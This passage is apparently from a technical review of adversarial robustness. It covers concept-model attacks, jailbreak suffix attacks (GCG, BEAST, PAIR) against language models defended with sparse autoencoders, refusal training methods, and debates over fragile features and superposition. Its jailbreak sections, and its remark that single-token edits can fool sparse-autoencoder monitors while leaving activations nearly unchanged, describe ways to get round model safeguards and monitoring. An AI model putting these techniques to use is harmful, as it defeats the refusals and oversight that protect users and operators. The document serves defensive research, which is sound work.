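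Attackers can change the concepts a model predicts without changing its predicted class. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, searched for small ℓ∞ changes to the input that erase a concept in this way. Such a change could hide a bone spur from a doctor reading the model's explanation of a knee X-ray, even though the severity grade stays the same. The table gives the share of targeted concepts that the attack altered on handwritten digits, birds and knee X-rays.

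| Training | Digits | Birds | Knees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Joint, with adversarial training | 22% | 32% | 5% |
| Part sequential, part joint, with adversarial training | 18% | 23% | 1% |

The last two rows use a loss-based remedy, adversarial training in which the attack targets the concept predictions instead of the class. Ordinary attacks on the class altered at most 4% of the concepts in the jointly trained models, so testing with only those attacks would have missed the problem.

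*Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) describes the reverse attack, a version of PGD that changes the predicted class but leaves every concept prediction unchanged. Whenever a pixel change is about to flip a concept, the algorithm cancels or reverses it. The attack can work even if the class depends only on the concepts, because *f* usually receives scores, not yes-or-no answers. Suppose a model assigns a bird to species A if its three concept scores add up to more than 2.2. Scores of 0.9 each give 2.7. If the attacker lowers each one to 0.6, all three concepts still count as present, but the total is 1.8 and the model no longer predicts species A.

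It is less clear whether a bottleneck makes the class prediction itself more robust. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Rasheed and colleagues that found higher accuracy under weak and moderate attacks, especially with sequential training. Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 classifier with a bottleneck model built on the same network. They attacked either an image generator's internal code, which varies the picture smoothly, or its list of concepts. With generated birds, the bottleneck model was more robust than the classifier to attacks on the code but less robust to attacks on the concepts.

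The concept attack is an odd test because a bird with different markings may really be a different species. The results also changed with the list of concepts. On a ten-class task, random changes to many concepts altered the bottleneck model's answer slightly less often than the ordinary model's with 27 concepts (9.29% against 9.42%), but more often with 36 (3.11% against 2.65%). Zhang and colleagues did not test pixel attacks, and they say their results are no substitute for such tests.

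### Sparse autoencoders inside language models

The usual attack on language models is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it was trained to refuse. The attacker isn't limited to small changes to the original input, so researchers report the attack's success rate, the share of harmful requests the model answers.

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) inserted a ready-made sparse autoencoder at one layer of each of six open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. All later layers receive the reconstruction *ĥ* in place of *h*, and the model's weights don't change. This method passes the deployment test but only half passes the identification test, because the dictionary picks out directions but nobody decides which are harmful.

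They used two attacks that add a meaningless suffix to the request. GCG uses gradients to suggest replacement tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps the best candidate it tries, while BEAST builds the suffix by searching through likely continuations without gradients. When the attacker optimised the suffix through the inserted layer, GCG's median success rate was 19.05%, compared with 55.0% on the original models. BEAST's was 9.7%, compared with 19.35%. The table shows the GCG results for each model, with about 218 requests in most cells. (The medians of these figures are 53.2% and 20.0%, slightly different from the reported ones.)

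| Model | No suffix, original | No suffix, defended | GCG, original | GCG, defended | GCG suffix made for original, used on defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 13.8% | 8.3% | 53.2% | 23.9% | 7.1% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 29.6% | 1.8% | 77.3% | 38.1% | 9.2% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 52.8% | 33.5% | 74.8% | 41.5% | 38.5% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 18.8% | 26.1% | 49.5% | 14.2% | 22.5% |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 21.6% | 10.1% | 43.1% | 5.5% | 18.1% |
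| Mistral 7B | 48.6% | 16.1% | 53.2% | 16.1% | 9.6% |

On both defended LLaMA models, the suffix optimised against the defence did worse than no suffix, and worse than a suffix made for the undefended model. BEAST did worse than no suffix on four of the six original models and five of the six defended ones. These attacks clearly miss successes that an attacker could get by leaving the suffix out. If the attacker can use whichever option in the table works best on each model, the median falls from 53.2% to 25.0%, which is still a large drop but smaller than the reported one.

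Gradients can pass through the autoencoder and still be a poor guide for an attack, so their presence doesn't rule out gradient masking, as Saiyed and colleagues argue it does. On LLaMA-3 8B, GCG ended with a 31% higher loss when the autoencoder was in place, and successive gradients pointed in much more similar directions. Either fewer successful suffixes exist, or GCG has more trouble finding them. Tripling the number of search steps might have distinguished these explanations, but the results given for the longer search are for suffixes transferred between the defended and undefended models. With the longer search, suffixes made against the defended LLaMA succeeded on the undefended model 64% of the time, up from 24%.

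The sparsity ablation has a similar limit. With an autoencoder at layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B, success rose steadily as more entries were allowed to be active:

| L0 | 11 | 36 | 68 | 138 | 310 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.9% | 3.2% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 21.2% |

All these suffixes were made for the undefended model, on which they succeeded 77.3% of the time. A sparser code changes the activations more, so a suffix tuned to the original ones is more likely to fail. The results don't establish that a sparser autoencoder would be harder to beat for an attacker who knows about it. Transferred suffixes also succeeded less often with the autoencoder at layer 5 (0.9%) than at layer 35 (51.4%).

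The autoencoder's effect on ordinary performance is unknown, because the study did not test general knowledge, reasoning or instruction following. It measures clean behaviour as the share of harmful requests the model answers without a suffix, so a model that could no longer write a coherent sentence would score very well. On LLaMA-3 8B, the autoencoder weakened refusals, raising this share from 18.8% to 26.1%. The results also depend on how success is judged. On 1,500 ready-made jailbreak prompts, the average success rate fell from 23.2% to 16.0% according to one automatic classifier and from 44.8% to 41.4% according to another. A third method, which looks for phrases of refusal, showed no improvement.

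### Training language models to resist

Adversarial fine-tuning is the loss-based defence closest to adversarial training for images. It searches for prompts that break the model and trains the model to refuse them. The search takes a lot of compute, as Saiyed and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps per suffix, whereas PGD needs about seven steps per training image.

Latent adversarial training avoids the search over words by attacking the activations. If *f* is the part of the model below a chosen layer and *g* the part above it, the objective is

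$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < 6}\; L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y\big) - L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

where *y* is a harmless reply and *ỹ* a harmful one. The attacker looks for a change *δ* that makes the harmful reply more likely and the harmless one less likely, and training adjusts the weights *θ* to reverse this. Activations are continuous, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels. In the version described below, it takes 16 steps.

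Circuit breakers use a loss that redirects harmful representations. It penalises similarity between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on harmful text until the two are at right angles. A second term keeps the activations on harmless text close to their original values. Both methods change only the model's weights, so they are loss-based, although their losses are computed from internal activations.

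Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, compared the two with CC-Delta, their own feature-level defence. CC-Delta runs each harmful request through the model twice, alone and inside a jailbreak prompt, and compares the sparse autoencoder's entries on the words of the request. A statistical test selects the entries that the jailbreak shifts consistently. At deployment, CC-Delta shifts those entries in the opposite direction.

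The table gives two scores out of 100 for each model. The first is safety, which is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the replies to twelve kinds of jailbreak. The second is the score on a test of following ordinary instructions. The CC-Delta scores are for the strongest setting that lowered no measure of usefulness by more than ten points.

| Model | Undefended | CC-Delta | Latent adversarial training | Circuit breakers |
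|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 53.9 / 65.7 | 63.3 / 56.4 | 91.3 / 44.6 | 83.2 / 46.3 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 56.2 / 81.1 | 70.5 / 71.9 | 99.3 / 25.7 | 87.4 / 35.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 67.5 / 84.5 | 74.1 / 77.7 | 99.8 / 17.4 | 74.3 / 85.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 / 80.2 | 70.4 / 72.8 | 79.5 / 76.5 | 86.2 / 77.0 |

On Qwen, both training methods beat CC-Delta on both scores, and on Llama, circuit breakers did so narrowly. On the Gemma models, training improved safety much more than CC-Delta did but also lowered the other score much more. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed within three points of the original in every case except latent adversarial training on Llama, where they fell by 9.5 points.

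Assogba and colleagues judge circuit breakers more harshly because their combined measure of usefulness includes fluency, which fell almost to zero on three of the models. But they measured fluency on replies to harmful requests, and circuit breakers work by garbling those replies. The comparison also somewhat disadvantages CC-Delta, because the training methods used about twice as much data. CC-Delta's main advantage is that the operator can adjust its strength without retraining. At full strength it scored about 99 for safety on all four models, but its fluency fell to 20 or below.

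The evidence that sparse features help is stronger when CC-Delta is compared with another form of steering. Contrastive activation addition makes the same kind of shift at the same layer, but without a dictionary. Both were tested against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt in response to the target's replies. Undefended Llama scored 17.3 for safety. When the loss of usefulness was limited to 25 points, CC-Delta raised the score to 66.7 and contrastive activation addition raised it to 18.3. CC-Delta's advantage was smaller on Gemma-2 9B, where the two methods raised the score from 19.4 to 34.1 and 22.4 respectively. PAIR adapts to the defended model's replies, but it isn't designed to defeat CC-Delta specifically.

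### Moving the features and losing information

Attackers can also target the dictionary itself. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks that replace or add a single token in a prompt, chosen to change which entries of *z* are active. In one example, this doubled the overlap between the prompt's active features and those of an unrelated text. In most of the scenarios tested, such changes could manipulate the features while barely changing the language model's own activations.

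This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the features to monitor a model. It matters less for the two defences above. If *h* hardly moves and the reconstruction is accurate, *ĥ* hardly moves either, whichever entries happen to be active. CC-Delta doesn't depend on the active entries at all. It adds the reconstruction error *h* − *ĥ* back after the shift, and because the decoder is linear apart from a constant, everything cancels except

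$$\tilde h = h + v$$

where *v* is a fixed vector that the operator can compute in advance. An attacker can't switch it off by moving features.

But the same formula undermines the original hope, because adding a constant vector removes no directions, so any change the attacker makes to *h* reaches the later layers in full. The dictionary helped to choose *v*, but the deployed model has no sparse bottleneck. A defender can have the bottleneck only by leaving out the reconstruction error, as Saiyed and colleagues did, and then the model loses whatever the dictionary failed to capture, useful or not.

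The features that CC-Delta selected also lacked the kind of meaning this hope requires. Effective steering often took tens to hundreds of them. Among the top 25 on Llama, one had a plausible label (legal limits on free speech), while others had labels such as health-conscious drinks and Java classes. All 25 were less active inside a jailbreak, and 19 were completely inactive, which suggests that these jailbreaks work more by suppressing features that a harmful request normally activates than by activating new ones.

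Finally, attacks on text optimise less effectively than attacks on images. PGD can move every pixel a little in the best direction, while GCG has to swap whole tokens, with the gradient as only a rough guide to what a swap will do. A low success rate may therefore reflect a poor search rather than a strong defence. An autoencoder inserted in an image classifier would face a harder test if it were attacked both with AutoAttack, run through the autoencoder, and with an attack designed for its dictionary. Stevens and colleagues have already trained sparse autoencoders on vision models, but they used them to study what individual features do and did not test them against attacks.

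## The argument from predictive but fragile features in the data

Channel modules and sparse dictionaries treat fragility as a fault inside the network. An influential argument traces it to the training data instead:

1. Images contain patterns that predict the correct label but that an attacker can reverse with a small change.
2. A loss that rewards only accuracy favours every predictive pattern, fragile or not.
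3. Ordinary training therefore produces fragile networks, however well it works.
4. Robustness requires a different objective or different data, and repairing individual neurons only treats a symptom.

Ilyas and colleagues argued for the first three steps. The remark about neurons goes beyond their argument and matters most for choosing a defence.

### Usefulness with and without an attacker

Under the definitions given earlier, a feature *f* is useful if it agrees with the label *y* on average, and robust if it does so under attack. Ilyas and colleagues also measure how strongly it agrees. They first shift and scale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. For positive *ρ* and *γ*, a feature is then *ρ*-useful if the average of *y f*(*x*) is at least *ρ*, and *γ*-robustly useful if the average after the worst allowed change to each input is at least *γ*.

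If the feature is a weighted sum of the inputs with weights *a*, the effect of the attack is easy to calculate. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, shows that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in B} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\lVert a\rVert_*}{s}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the weighted sum. For an ℓ∞ attacker, ‖*a*‖\* is the sum of the absolute weights, which is the quantity that made the linear classifier at the start of the report so easy to attack.

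### A task where accuracy requires fragility

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which the most accurate classifier must be fragile. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input equals *y* with probability 0.95 and −*y* otherwise. Each of the *d* remaining inputs is a random number with mean *ηy* and variance 1. Suppose *d* is 10,000 and *η* is 0.03.

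One of these weak inputs alone gives the right label only 51.2% of the time. But the noise mostly cancels in their average, which has a mean of 0.03*y* and a standard deviation of 0.01, so the sign of the average is almost always right. An attacker who can move every input by 0.06 can shift the mean to −0.03*y*, which makes the sign almost always wrong. The same attacker can't change the sign of the first input, which is always +1 or −1.

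| | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 0.90 | 0.84 | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the weak inputs | 0.95 | −0.95 | 99.87% | 0.13% |

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no combination of the inputs avoids the conflict between clean and robust accuracy. If *p* is the reliability of the first input and *e* is a classifier's error rate on clean examples, its robust accuracy is at most *ep*/(1 − *p*), or 19*e* here.

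Suppose the attacker makes the weak inputs point to the wrong class and leaves the first input alone. An attacked example whose first input is correct then looks exactly like a clean example from the other class whose first input is misleading. Only 5% of clean examples have a misleading first input, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of them. But 95% of attacked examples look like these clean examples and belong to the opposite class. The classifier therefore gets at most a fifth of that 95% right, or 19% of all attacked examples. This limit rises to 76% at 96% clean accuracy, and to 95% at 95% clean accuracy.

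More training data wouldn't help, because the limit applies even to a classifier that knows the exact probabilities, but the choice of loss matters. For slightly larger *η*, Tsipras and colleagues prove that a standard linear classifier trained on the ordinary loss has clean accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%. Training the same classifier on the worst-case loss gives 95% for both.

The trade-off is built into this task, so it doesn't prove that real images force the same choice. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar task in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training still finds a fragile one, which is all the argument requires. The measured effect on accuracy also depends on the amount of data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST with few training images, but reduced it on the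 full training sets they tried.

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training image. They used PGD, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, to alter the image so that an ordinary network predicted the target class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the altered images look like normal photographs with the wrong labels. The team then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered images with the correct labels.

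In one version they chose the target class at random. In the other they always chose the next class in the list, so they labelled every cat "deer" and every dog "frog".

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset with nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The shifted labels provide the stronger evidence. A network that learned from them to recognise cats by their shape would label the cats in the test set as deer. The CIFAR-10 network gave the shifted label to only 16.2% of test images and the correct one to 43.7%, so it must have learned largely from the small changes made by the attack. When Ilyas and colleagues made the changes with an adversarially trained network instead, a network trained on the resulting images gave the shifted label to 65.5%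 of test images and the correct one to 5.8%.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and obtained 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones.

### Removing the fragile features from the images

If fragile features in the data make networks fragile, ordinary training on data without those features should produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to try to remove them. For each training image, they took an unrelated image, adjusted its pixels until the network's second-to-last layer gave nearly the same output as for the original, and gave the result the original's label. Patterns that the robust network ignores should then come from the unrelated image and have no connection with the label. As a control, they repeated the process with an ordinary network. The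 table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy, with attack budgets measured in the ℓ2 norm.

| Training | Clean | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

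Changing only the data made ordinary training produce a much more robust network, but most of the benefit of adversarial training was missing. The result also depended indirectly on the worst-case loss, since the rebuilt images came from a network trained with it.

Larger attacks remove nearly all of the benefit. In Crawford and colleagues' version, accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks was 42.2% at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network at 8/255. They argue that this happens because robust features are partly made up of fragile ones. Rebuilding an image to preserve the robust features therefore also preserves fragile components, which ordinary training can use separately. If they are right, a defender can't rely on cleaning the data and leaving the loss unchanged.

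### Could something else have taught the network?

An attack that pushes an image towards "aeroplane" may make it slightly bluer, and blueness is a robust clue that people also use. When the labels are random, even a faint robust clue can help a network learn. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leakage with ten linear features that were provably robust to small changes. A classifier that used only these features reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set after training on the random labels, but 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, after training on the shifted ones. Leakage therefore explains part of the 63.3% accuracy from random labels but apparently none of the 43.7% from shifted labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, reply that they designed the shifted labels to deal with this problem.

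In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when no adversarial attack has changed the images. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for just two passes, used it to label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 images that it got wrong. A new network trained on these images with their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels pass on information about the first network, as in distillation.

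Engstrom and colleagues accept that something like distillation occurs but argue that it transfers features. If the first network's features didn't predict labels on new images, a network that copied them would do badly on the test set. This is a good reply, but Wallace's result still shows that learning from wrong labels doesn't prove that the features are fragile. A network may mistake a horse on grass for a frog because of the green background, which people can see too. The evidence for fragility comes from the shifted labels, where the visible content points to the wrong class.

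### Adversarial examples that are not features

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) objects that some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network. Nakkiran designed an attack that fools one network while ten others, trained the same way from different random starting weights, still give the original label. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it succeeded against its target 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD.

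Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. The table compares the results with those of Ilyas and colleagues.

| How the training images were made | Test images given the correct label | Test images given the shifted label |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues: PGD, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Nakkiran: PGD, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran: PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
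| Nakkiran: non-transferring attack, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new network learned almost nothing about the correct labels from the non-transferring attack. The third row also qualifies the original result, because with this common form of PGD the network learned more from the visible content than from the perturbations.

Nakkiran gives an example in which a network is fragile although the data contain no fragile pattern. The task is to tell all-white images from all-black ones. The pixels have a little noise, and 10% of the images have the wrong label. Pixel values are close to +1 or −1, and a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 trained until it fits 99.9% of the labels fails on almost every test image after changes of 0.01 per pixel. The same network is robust after a single pass through the data, so the fragility comes from memorising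 the wrong labels.

Engstrom and colleagues agree that some adversarial examples come from quirks and others from fragile features. They claim that fixing the quirks can't be enough while networks also depend on fragile features.

The share of each kind depends on the size of the attack. Crawford and colleagues compared each attacked network with four others trained in the same way. If the attack barely changed the average prediction of the other four, they treated it as exploiting a quirk, which they call a bug. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that changed this average prediction by less than a tenth of the typical difference between clean images of the two classes.

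| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, almost every successful attack on the ordinary network also affected the others, but more than a third of the successful attacks on the adversarially trained network did not. This doesn't mean that adversarial training creates bugs, since far fewer attacks succeed against the adversarially trained network. The measure also relies on the assumption that what similar networks have in common comes from the data, when it could come from their shared architecture and training method.

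Sharpness-aware minimisation (middle column) trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly. It reduced the share of bugs, but altering predictive features still took an average ℓ∞ change of only 0.013, the same as with ordinary training. Adversarial training raised that average to 0.051.

### Do the features belong to the data?

A feature that carries real information about images should be useful for more than classification. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether robust and non-robust features meet this standard, using three methods that learn without labels. Contrastive learning matches different versions of the same image, masked-image modelling fills in missing patches, and a diffusion model removes noise. They trained networks on images rebuilt to contain either robust or non-robust features, then trained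 a linear classifier on what each network had learned. They divided each classifier's accuracy by the accuracy obtained with natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the three methods and ordinary classification was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to classification. Their results don't contradict the argument about classifiers, because a shortcut that predicts labels can lower a classification loss. The non-robust images also look like unrelated images with faint patterns added. Representing those patterns does little to help a network learn to fill in patches, whether or not the patterns are informative. The experiment therefore gives some support to the second step of the argument, that the training objective determines which patterns a network uses.

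Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute fragility to the network's representation. They suggest that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so useful features interfere with one another when an attack activates them. They argue that this would also explain how a network can learn from mislabelled attacked images. If so, the experiment with those images can't be used to distinguish their explanation from the one based on fragile features in the data.

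### What fragile features contribute in medical images

Medical images are a practical test of how much accuracy a network loses without fragile features. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five collections of small medical images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They report balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally. Networks trained only on the mislabelled attacked images reached 59.24% on tissue samples, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%.

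They then trained networks with TRADES to discourage the use of fragile features. They compared these networks with ordinary ones on clean images and on images with corruptions such as blur, noise and altered contrast.

| | Tissue samples | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, clean | 88.55% | 82.90% |
| TRADES, clean | 76.08% | 72.60% |
| Ordinary training, corrupted | 24.89% | 27.72% |
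| TRADES, corrupted | 45.78% | 60.90% |
| TRADES, AutoAttack | 57.45% | 59.00% |

TRADES lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 12 points across the five collections, but it improved accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points on every collection except the pneumonia X-rays. The ordinary networks scored almost zero under AutoAttack. A hospital might reasonably prefer the ordinary network if it uses the same scanner and processing for every image, but might not if it receives images of varying quality.

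The figures for fragile features alone are probably too high, because Mouton and colleagues used random labels, which allow the leakage that Goh measured. The loss of clean accuracy under TRADES may also overstate what fragile features contribute, since adversarial training can lower accuracy for other reasons, such as its need for a larger network. The study used low-resolution images and artificial corruptions, and it didn't train the ordinary networks on corrupted images. Doing so might have narrowed the gap.

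### What follows for the choice of defence

The argument makes a strong case against repairing an ordinary network without information about what an attacker can change. Such a network has learned to use whatever predicts the label, and its loss does not distinguish fragile patterns from robust ones. Further training on the same loss after the repair can bring the fragile patterns back.

But this doesn't mean the loss has to change. In the task with 10,000 weak inputs, a defender could discard those inputs and keep the first, which gives 95% accuracy with or without an attack. Similarly, Tsipras and colleagues trained an ordinary linear classifier on only the MNIST features that were relatively well correlated with the label, and it was robust without adversarial training. A defence needs a way to distinguish fragile patterns from robust ones. Adversarial training does this by running attacks,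 while a feature-level defence could do it by measuring how far an attack moves each feature.

In a deep network, it is hard to find the right features to remove. They may not correspond to single neurons, as in the earlier example of cats and lorries. Goh found a similar difficulty in CIFAR-10 images of lorries and frogs. None of the principal components was both very useful and very fragile, but many weak, fragile components together made a feature that was both.

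Most of the channel modules described earlier avoid the main objection because they are trained on attacked images. As far as the argument goes, a module could still add to the robustness of adversarial training, and there is room for improvement because some bug-like attacks still succeed against adversarially trained networks. The argument also doesn't support every change of loss. Sharpness-aware minimisation, for example, leaves the fragile features as easy to reverse as before.

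If fragile features contribute to clean accuracy, any defence that stops a network from using them will probably lower that accuracy, whether the defence acts on the loss or on the features. A feature-level defence that makes an ordinary network highly robust without lowering its clean accuracy would therefore be surprising, and gradient masking is the first explanation to rule out.

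## The argument from interference between features

A feature can also be fragile because of how a layer stores it. Networks seem to represent more features than their layers have dimensions, so the directions of some features overlap, and activating one feature disturbs the readouts of others. This interference stays small on natural images because they activate few features at once. An attacker can activate combinations that never occur in natural images, so that many small disturbances add up. If attacks work this way, a network with less interference should be harder to attack, and a defence should change the representation instead of the loss.

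Gorton and Lewis think interference between features may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Elhage and colleagues, who proposed the link in 2022, were hesitant to say how much it matters in practice.

### Storing three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in toy models, which are very small networks trained on artificial data whose true features are known. The model squeezes a list of feature values *x* into a shorter list *h* and then tries to recover the original values:

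$$h = Wx \qquad \hat x = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Column *w_i* of *W* is the direction that stores feature *i*. If every direction has length 1, the readout of feature *i*, before the bias *b* and the ReLU, is

$$w_i^{\top}h = x_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(w_i^{\top}w_j)\,x_j$$

The sum on the right is the interference. It is zero for every input only if all the directions are at right angles to each other, which is impossible when there are more features than dimensions.

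Whether training produces superposition depends on how often the features are active. Elhage and colleagues trained a model to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all five were always active, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the model stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

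*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an overlap of −0.5. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative readouts to zero, so the recovery is perfect. If the first two features are active, each comes out at half strength. If all three are equally active, the directions cancel and *h* is zero, as it would be for a blank input. The network loses almost nothing from this arrangement when the features rarely occur together, but an attacker can erase all three by activating them equally.

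Some real layers have to store overlapping directions. ResNet-18 computes 1,000 class scores for ImageNet from 512 numbers, so the directions for the classes can't all be at right angles. On CIFAR-10 the same network has ten classes and 512 numbers, so the class directions don't need to overlap, although finer features still might. A neuron can also respond to several unrelated things without superposition. In the earlier example of cats and lorries, both neurons mixed fur with the nameless pixel pattern, but the directions for the two patterns were at right angles.

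### How far an attacker can move a readout

Suppose a layer stores 100 features in 20 dimensions, with unit-length directions spread as evenly as possible. Evenly here means that *WW*ᵀ is 100/20, or 5, times the identity matrix. An attacker changes the feature values by *δ*, whose ℓ2 length is at most *e*. The readout of feature *i* then moves by *w_i*ᵀ*Wδ*, which is largest when *δ* points the same way as *W*ᵀ*w_i*:

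$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le e} w_i^{\top}W\delta = e\,\lVert W^{\top}w_i\rVert_2 = e\sqrt{w_i^{\top}WW^{\top}w_i} = e\sqrt{\tfrac{100}{20}} \approx 2.24e$$

Without any overlap, the same attacker could move the readout by only *e*.

Most of the movement in feature *i*'s readout comes from the other features. A typical overlap between two directions is about 0.2. The best attack changes feature *i* by 0.45*e*, which moves the readout by the same amount. It also changes each of the other 99 features by about 0.09*e*, and together these changes move the readout by 1.79*e*. An attacker who can't change feature *i* can still move its readout by 2*e*.

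Rearranging the directions can't lower this figure for all the features at once. Shi and colleagues give a classic lower bound on the total squared overlap between *d* unit-length directions in *m* dimensions:

$$\sum_{i\neq j}(w_i^{\top}w_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{d(d-m)}{m}$$

For 100 features in 20 dimensions the bound is 400, and the even arrangement reaches it. Dividing the readout by 5 would reduce its average error as an estimate of the feature, but would shrink the signal and the interference by the same factor.

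The calculation ignores biases and the ReLU. With a readout bias of −0.25, for example, an attack on an inactive feature has no effect until *e* exceeds 0.25/2.24, or about 0.11. If the feature is already active and its readout is well above 0.25, the attack changes the output by the full amount despite the bias. The calculation also assumes the attacker can change feature values directly, whereas a real attacker changes pixels, and the earlier layers determine which feature changes are possible.

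A factor of 2.24 is also modest. The factor grows only with the square root of the number of features per dimension, so reaching 10 would take 100 features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis argue that the effect builds up because each layer passes its disturbed activations to the next, but they don't calculate by how much.

### Changing superposition in toy models

Elhage and colleagues measured how much attacks worsened the toy model's reconstruction, with an ℓ2 budget of 10% of the average input length. As they made the features sparser and superposition formed, vulnerability rose to more than three times that of a model without superposition, closely following the number of features stored per dimension. They derived the attacks from the weights because gradient-based attacks struggled on very sparse inputs, where the ReLUs were off 99% of the time. Using only gradient-based attacks would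 have made the models with the most superposition look safer than they were, a problem known as gradient masking.

Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They trained 30 models, varying how often the features were active from 10% to 100% of the time, and attacked each with a single gradient step after adding a little noise. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a sharp dip where the model stored its features as pairs in opposite directions. Vulnerability therefore depends on how the directions are arranged as well as how many there are.

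Even in these models, the researchers could only control superposition indirectly, by changing how often the features were active. This also changes the inputs the attack starts from. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should hide the effect rather than create it, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs active for an attack to exploit.

They then tested the reverse direction by training on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, the adversarially trained models stored fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. In one pair they compared closely, the average overlap in the ordinary model was twice that in the robust one. But many robust models were even harder to attack than expected from their level of superposition, so reduced superposition can't fully explain their robustness.

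Elhage and colleagues had also tried adversarial training, with less success. It reduced superposition, but eliminating superposition required perturbations 80% as long as the input vector.

### Predicting attacks from class directions

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied classifiers, where the weights that compute each class score give a known direction. In their synthetic task, the input consists of pieces of evidence for *k* classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. A linear network compresses the input into *m* dimensions and computes the class scores from those. The researchers can recalculate the correct class after any change to the input, so they never count an attack as successful if it changed the correct class.

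If *W*ₑ compresses the input, and *w_s* and *w_t* are the directions of the original class and the attacker's target, the ℓ2 change that most increases the target's lead is

$$\delta \;\propto\; W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$$

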